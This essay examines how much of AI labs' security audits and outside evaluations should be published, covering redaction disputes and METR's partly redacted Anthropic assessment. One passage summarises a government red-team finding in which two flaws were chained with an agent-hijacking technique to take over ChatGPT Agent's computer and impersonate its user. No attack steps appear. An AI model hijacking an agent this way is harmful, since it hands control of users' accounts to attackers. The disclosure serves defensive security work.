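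The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes even less. It became more cautious about security information after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2004 it stopped publishing the results of security inspections. Since 2006 it has released the cover letters of the inspection reports. In each letter, the commission names the plant and says whether inspectors found a security problem and, if so, whether its significance was very low or greater. It usually adds that the plant corrected the problem, or put temporary protection in place, before the inspectors left. Neighbours do not learn whether the problem involved a fence, a guard or a computer.

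The Bank of England's reports on CBEST, its programme of simulated attacks on banks, describe recurring weaknesses, such as poorly protected passwords, excessive permissions and slow detection of intruders, without naming the banks. This works partly because readers don't know which banks were tested that year. The Government Analysis Function makes the same point about surveys, where people are harder to identify if nobody knows whether they took part. A regulator that tests all five leading labs every year can't offer that protection, because readers would know which labs it tested.

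The regulator could still publish themes if several labs shared the same weakness. Suppose three of the five labs had left factory passwords on some of their devices, as with Heron, the imaginary backup server. The regulator could warn all five privately, give them a month to check, and then publish the theme without saying how many labs were affected. Publishing it immediately would encourage attackers to try factory passwords everywhere.

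### Publishing after the repair

Software companies already ask people to wait before publishing a flaw. OpenAI, for example, asks anyone who reports one not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how much a company can disclose once flaws are fixed.

In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and published its account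 on 12 September.

The account gives the number of flaws, their effect, the success rate and the time to repair, but leaves out the steps of the attack. It also says that Britain's AI Security Institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Some concerned settings that let harmful material through without triggering the company's checks. OpenAI says it made a range of improvements to fix these, but it doesn't give the outcome of each report.

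NIST, which houses CAISI, and UK AISI both confirmed the work but referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the details. So the companies decided how to describe their own weaknesses, and had good reason to choose cases they had fixed quickly. The flaws OpenAI described were in its products and safeguards, so its account doesn't show whether it would be as open about a weakness in how it protects its model weights.

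The British government published fuller figures on its own weaknesses in June 2026. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that staff used AI models to search the public code of nine government departments and recorded 407 findings. The government named some types of weakness, including ways to bypass a login and to run an attacker's code remotely. It also said that departments had fixed every critical or high-risk weakness they judged exploitable, and had found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Attackers could have run the same search because the code was already public, so the departments had a strong reason to fix the flaws before announcing them.

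If the regulator always waited for the repair before telling the public, people might hear nothing for two years about a structural weakness, such as the 400 researchers' ability to copy the weights. The regulator could instead say that the lab has one major weakness that will take more than a year to fix, and report every six months whether the work is on schedule. A thief would learn that a lasting weakness exists, but not what it is.

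### What to publish about each lab

A regulator should probably name the labs and publish a few facts about each, but not the number of open findings. That number depends on how hard the testers searched, so Lab A's 16 findings might only mean that its testers were more thorough than Lab D's. The regulator should adopt this approach before its first report, to avoid the trouble that the electricity industry's penalty notices caused.

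| Fact | What it might say about Lab A | What the public learns | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope of the test** | "Testers spent 12 weeks attacking the systems that store the weights, starting with an ordinary staff account" | How far to trust the result | Little, unless it names systems that the testers skipped |
| **Share repaired on time** | "Most critical findings in the past three years" | Whether the lab acts on its audits | Almost nothing about current weaknesses |
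| **Trend** | "Better than last year" | Whether the lab is improving | Very little |
| **Rating** | "Below the required security level" | Whether the lab is secure enough | Which lab might be easiest to rob |

The share of findings repaired on time probably offers the most information for the least risk, because it reflects how the lab behaves and reveals little about its current weaknesses. When there are few findings, words such as "most" or "all" are safer than an exact percentage, since a reader who saw 93.75% could work out that the lab had probably repaired 15 of 16. A lab could also improve its score by negotiating generous deadlines, so the regulator should set the deadlines itself and say whether it has extended any.

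A summary should state the audit's scope alongside any other fact it gives, since the public can't interpret a good rating or trend without knowing what the testers examined. The trend is safe to publish but vague, because a lab could improve every year and still be easy to steal from.

The rating answers the public's main question, but it is also the riskiest part to publish. If only one lab falls below the required level, intelligence services will learn from its rating which lab to target first. The risk is smaller when the rating is broad and attackers could already guess it. The press has already put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, so spies would learn little from an official rating to that effect. For a lab with an unexpectedly poor result, the regulator could wait six months before publishing the rating, to give the lab time to improve. It should then publish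 the rating even if the lab hasn't improved, because otherwise a lab could keep a bad rating secret by never fixing the problem.

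## Who decides what is redacted, and how can outsiders check?

The lab usually decides what to remove from the public version of an outside review, and outsiders can check very little of that decision. The best-documented disputes concern evidence about AI models' abilities and safety, not security findings, but labs have similar incentives in both cases.

### What the labs promised and what they asked for

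In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Both companies invited evaluators to work inside their offices with roughly the same access as employees.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied on 18 September with a list of conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories wanted the same access as a lab's own assessors, freedom to publish, direct contact with the board and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each lab to admit several evaluators with different specialities, which would make it harder for a lab to rely on a single friendly one.

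The labs had promised to give up some control, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take those secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The second restriction has a drawback, because someone who has seen two labs can tell when one of them is unusually careless.

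*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say when the cuts are large.

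Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but the companies conceded part of the story in their replies. A newcomer may well fail to recognise a trade secret, so Anthropic has a reason to read the newcomer's report first. But a right to approve the report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

Anthropic's terms with METR also changed over the autumn. For a summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text. For a review that came out on 20 October, Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

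Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October an arrangement under which METR would get employee-like access and publish its results. In METR's next assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. Anthropic therefore decided what evidence readers could see, though METR kept control of its conclusions. The evaluators had asked for more, but this improves on a veto because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

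### METR's redacted assessment

The first big test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

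Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the cuts included an analysis of what might slow that acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to a passage quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

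Readers can still use the result if they separate what the published evidence supports from what METR asks them to take on trust. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In the published part, Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The public evidence therefore supports "faster" fairly well but "twice as fast" only loosely. To be confident in the second claim, readers have to rely on METR's record and the fact that it wasn't paid.

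Outsiders can also ask whom the redactions protect. Anthropic let METR publish some criticism. Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

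That criticism embarrassed Anthropic's safety staff more than its sales staff, because investors generally like to hear that a company is progressing quickly. The case doesn't show whether Anthropic would be as relaxed about a finding that could lower the company's value.

### What carries over to a security audit

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions and tell competent evaluators from lenient ones.

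This works less well for a security audit, because to prove that Heron, the imaginary backup server, still had its factory password, the auditor would have to publish the steps for logging in. Outsiders also can't check the auditor's findings. Anyone can run a benchmark on a released model, but testing a lab's network without permission is a crime. The public therefore has to trust a security auditor more than it has to trust METR.

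However, many security secrets stop being useful to attackers once the flaw is fixed, whereas a good training method helps rivals until they discover it themselves. METR's list of missing evidence would also suit a security audit if the auditor kept the categories broad, because an entry such as "Evidence about backups: removed" would tell a thief where to look.

The conflict of interest is worse in security because the lab can always give a respectable reason for a redaction. Suppose an auditor writes that "Heron, at the second office, still had its factory password 14 months after the lab promised to change it". Removing the name and the office protects the lab from attackers, while removing the 14 months protects its managers, and perhaps its share price if the company is about to go public. If the lab blacks out the whole sentence and labels it "cybersecurity", a reader can't tell which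 motive the lab had. The auditor can tell by removing the names and methods and asking what an attacker would gain from the rest.

An auditor who makes that objection may be disagreeing with the company that pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

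### Who could decide

| Who decides | Main advantage | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab** | Knows best which details are secret and what an attacker could combine them with | Removes embarrassments along with secrets |
| **The auditor** | Has read the whole report and can spot a misleading cut | Gives way to a paying client, or misses a danger that only the lab could see |
| **The regulator** | Can compare labs and overrule them | Hides its own mistakes, and withholds too much because officials fear blame for a leak |
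| **A court** | Has no stake in the result | Decides late, and defers to whoever claims expertise |
| **An independent panel** | Can include security experts with no stake in the lab | Works slowly, and gives thieves another copy to steal |

Courts can be very slow. In the electricity case, the judge had still not ruled a year after receiving the sample penalty notices.

When a US agency refuses a request for a classified document, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several departments. The panel has released at least some extra text from most of the documents it has reviewed. That suggests agencies often withhold too much, although people probably appeal against the weakest refusals. Appeals can wait for years, which would be far too long for an annual audit.

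Under a sensible compromise, the lab would propose redactions, the auditor would object to any it thought unjustified, and the regulator would decide within about 30 days. A small panel could hear appeals, including complaints that the regulator was protecting itself. The disputed text should stay hidden until the dispute is settled, because publication can't be undone. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. The auditor should keep those corrections separate from the redactions, or a lab could soften a finding by disputing its wording.

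### Checks on the person with the black pen

The easiest check is a stated reason for each redaction. FOIA already requires federal agencies to mark which exemption they used, normally at the point of deletion. Anthropic gave one general reason for all its redactions to METR's assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for the full report or an explanation of each redaction. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December with the same general reason. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

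Readers can't detect a misleading summary from the reasons for redactions alone, so the auditor should also state whether the public version gives a fair picture of the full one. METR (2025) did something close to this for Anthropic's pilot risk report, judging the redactions justified on balance. A company can also mislead by omitting information from the start, which leaves no visible redaction, so the auditor's statement should cover such omissions too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, says that METR had not reviewed whether excluding the non-public evidence was appropriate.

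Outside readers can catch mistakes when they see the evidence. In its review of the same February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and thought the report itself didn't establish this.

Somebody also has to keep the full text so that investigators can later check whether the redactions were made honestly. Storing it with an evaluator is risky. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. It believes nobody reached anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. For a security audit, the lab could keep the text while the regulator holds a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

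Each redaction should have an expiry date. Heron's name, for example, might be released a year after the lab scraps the server. The auditor's conclusions should expire too. Brundage and colleagues want each one to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. If last year's result assumed that the lab's data centres would stay the same, the lab could no longer advertise it after opening a new one.

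Legislators can, at least in principle, read what the public can't. Byrne (2026) responded to White's refusal the same day by asking, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for keeping trade secrets out of print but argued that it "does not preclude" showing them to a committee. Byrne is right, but Anthropic has reason to hesitate, because in 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, then published about 250 pages of them. For security findings, a closed briefing where members read the report but don't keep a copy would be safer. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers more power to insist.

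Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, can usually read an agency's confidential files and report on how it used them. They are a good check on a regulator that redacts to protect itself, but the president can dismiss them, as President Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

The last check is an objection from someone who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions. California's SB 53 protects lab employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. It doesn't appear to protect an outside auditor's staff, who would be well placed to notice a dishonest redaction. Without a safe official route, people talk to reporters, as they did about the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times described in December.

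### Does secrecy shield weak regulators?

US rules forbid banks to reveal what their supervisors find. The Federal Reserve made an exception after Silicon Valley Bank, which it supervised, failed in March 2023. That April, it published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with confidential letters and ratings.

The review showed that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had issued six findings in November 2021 about how the bank would raise cash in a crisis, yet it kept a good overall rating until August 2022. The Fed concluded that its supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses or push it hard enough to fix the ones they found.

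Secrecy had hidden the supervisors' slowness as well as the bank's weaknesses. If a congressional committee had known in 2022 that the bank had three times as many open findings as its peers, it could have asked why. The evidence that secrecy caused the bank to fail is weaker. The bank's published accounts had shown since autumn 2022 that unrealised losses on its bonds were about as large as its capital, yet most depositors did nothing until March 2023. Publishing the findings in late 2022 might only have started the run sooner.

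Evidence from banking suggests that publicity changes how supervisors behave. In *Observing Enforcement* (2022), Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy studied a 1989 law that made US bank regulators publish their formal enforcement orders. Afterwards, regulators issued more orders, intervened earlier, and relied more on warning signs that the public could see, but they also used more standard phrases in the orders. Publicity might likewise lead an AI regulator to act faster but write less useful reports.

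General facts about a lab's weaknesses are safer to publish than general facts about a bank's. Even vague news of a bank's troubles can cause a run, but a thief can't do much with the news that a lab has missed four repair deadlines. Publishing such facts would let outsiders see when a regulator is failing to act, with little risk to security.

### Does confidentiality make firms more candid?

Regulators reply that companies tell them more when the conversation is private. A lab that expects its admissions to become public will have its lawyers review every answer.

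Aviation provides some of the best evidence for this. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The programme has since received more than two million reports.

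This history suggests that people are franker with a body that can't punish them, which is an argument for letting an auditor hear the details first. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect, though. Pilots gain protection from penalties as well as privacy, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain their frankness. NASA can also protect pilots by publishing reports without names because there are so many of them, but with only five labs, readers could work out which one a report described.

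METR's experience at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic might not have opened its files if it couldn't redact the result. This is a single case, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have shown METR under stricter terms.

Candour matters less when an auditor can test a system directly. A penetration tester who logs in to Heron doesn't need the lab to admit that the password is weak. Candour matters more for problems that a test won't reveal, such as a manager's decision to postpone a repair. Even then, the need for candour is a reason to keep the conversation private, but it gives the regulator little reason to hide how many repair deadlines the lab has missed.
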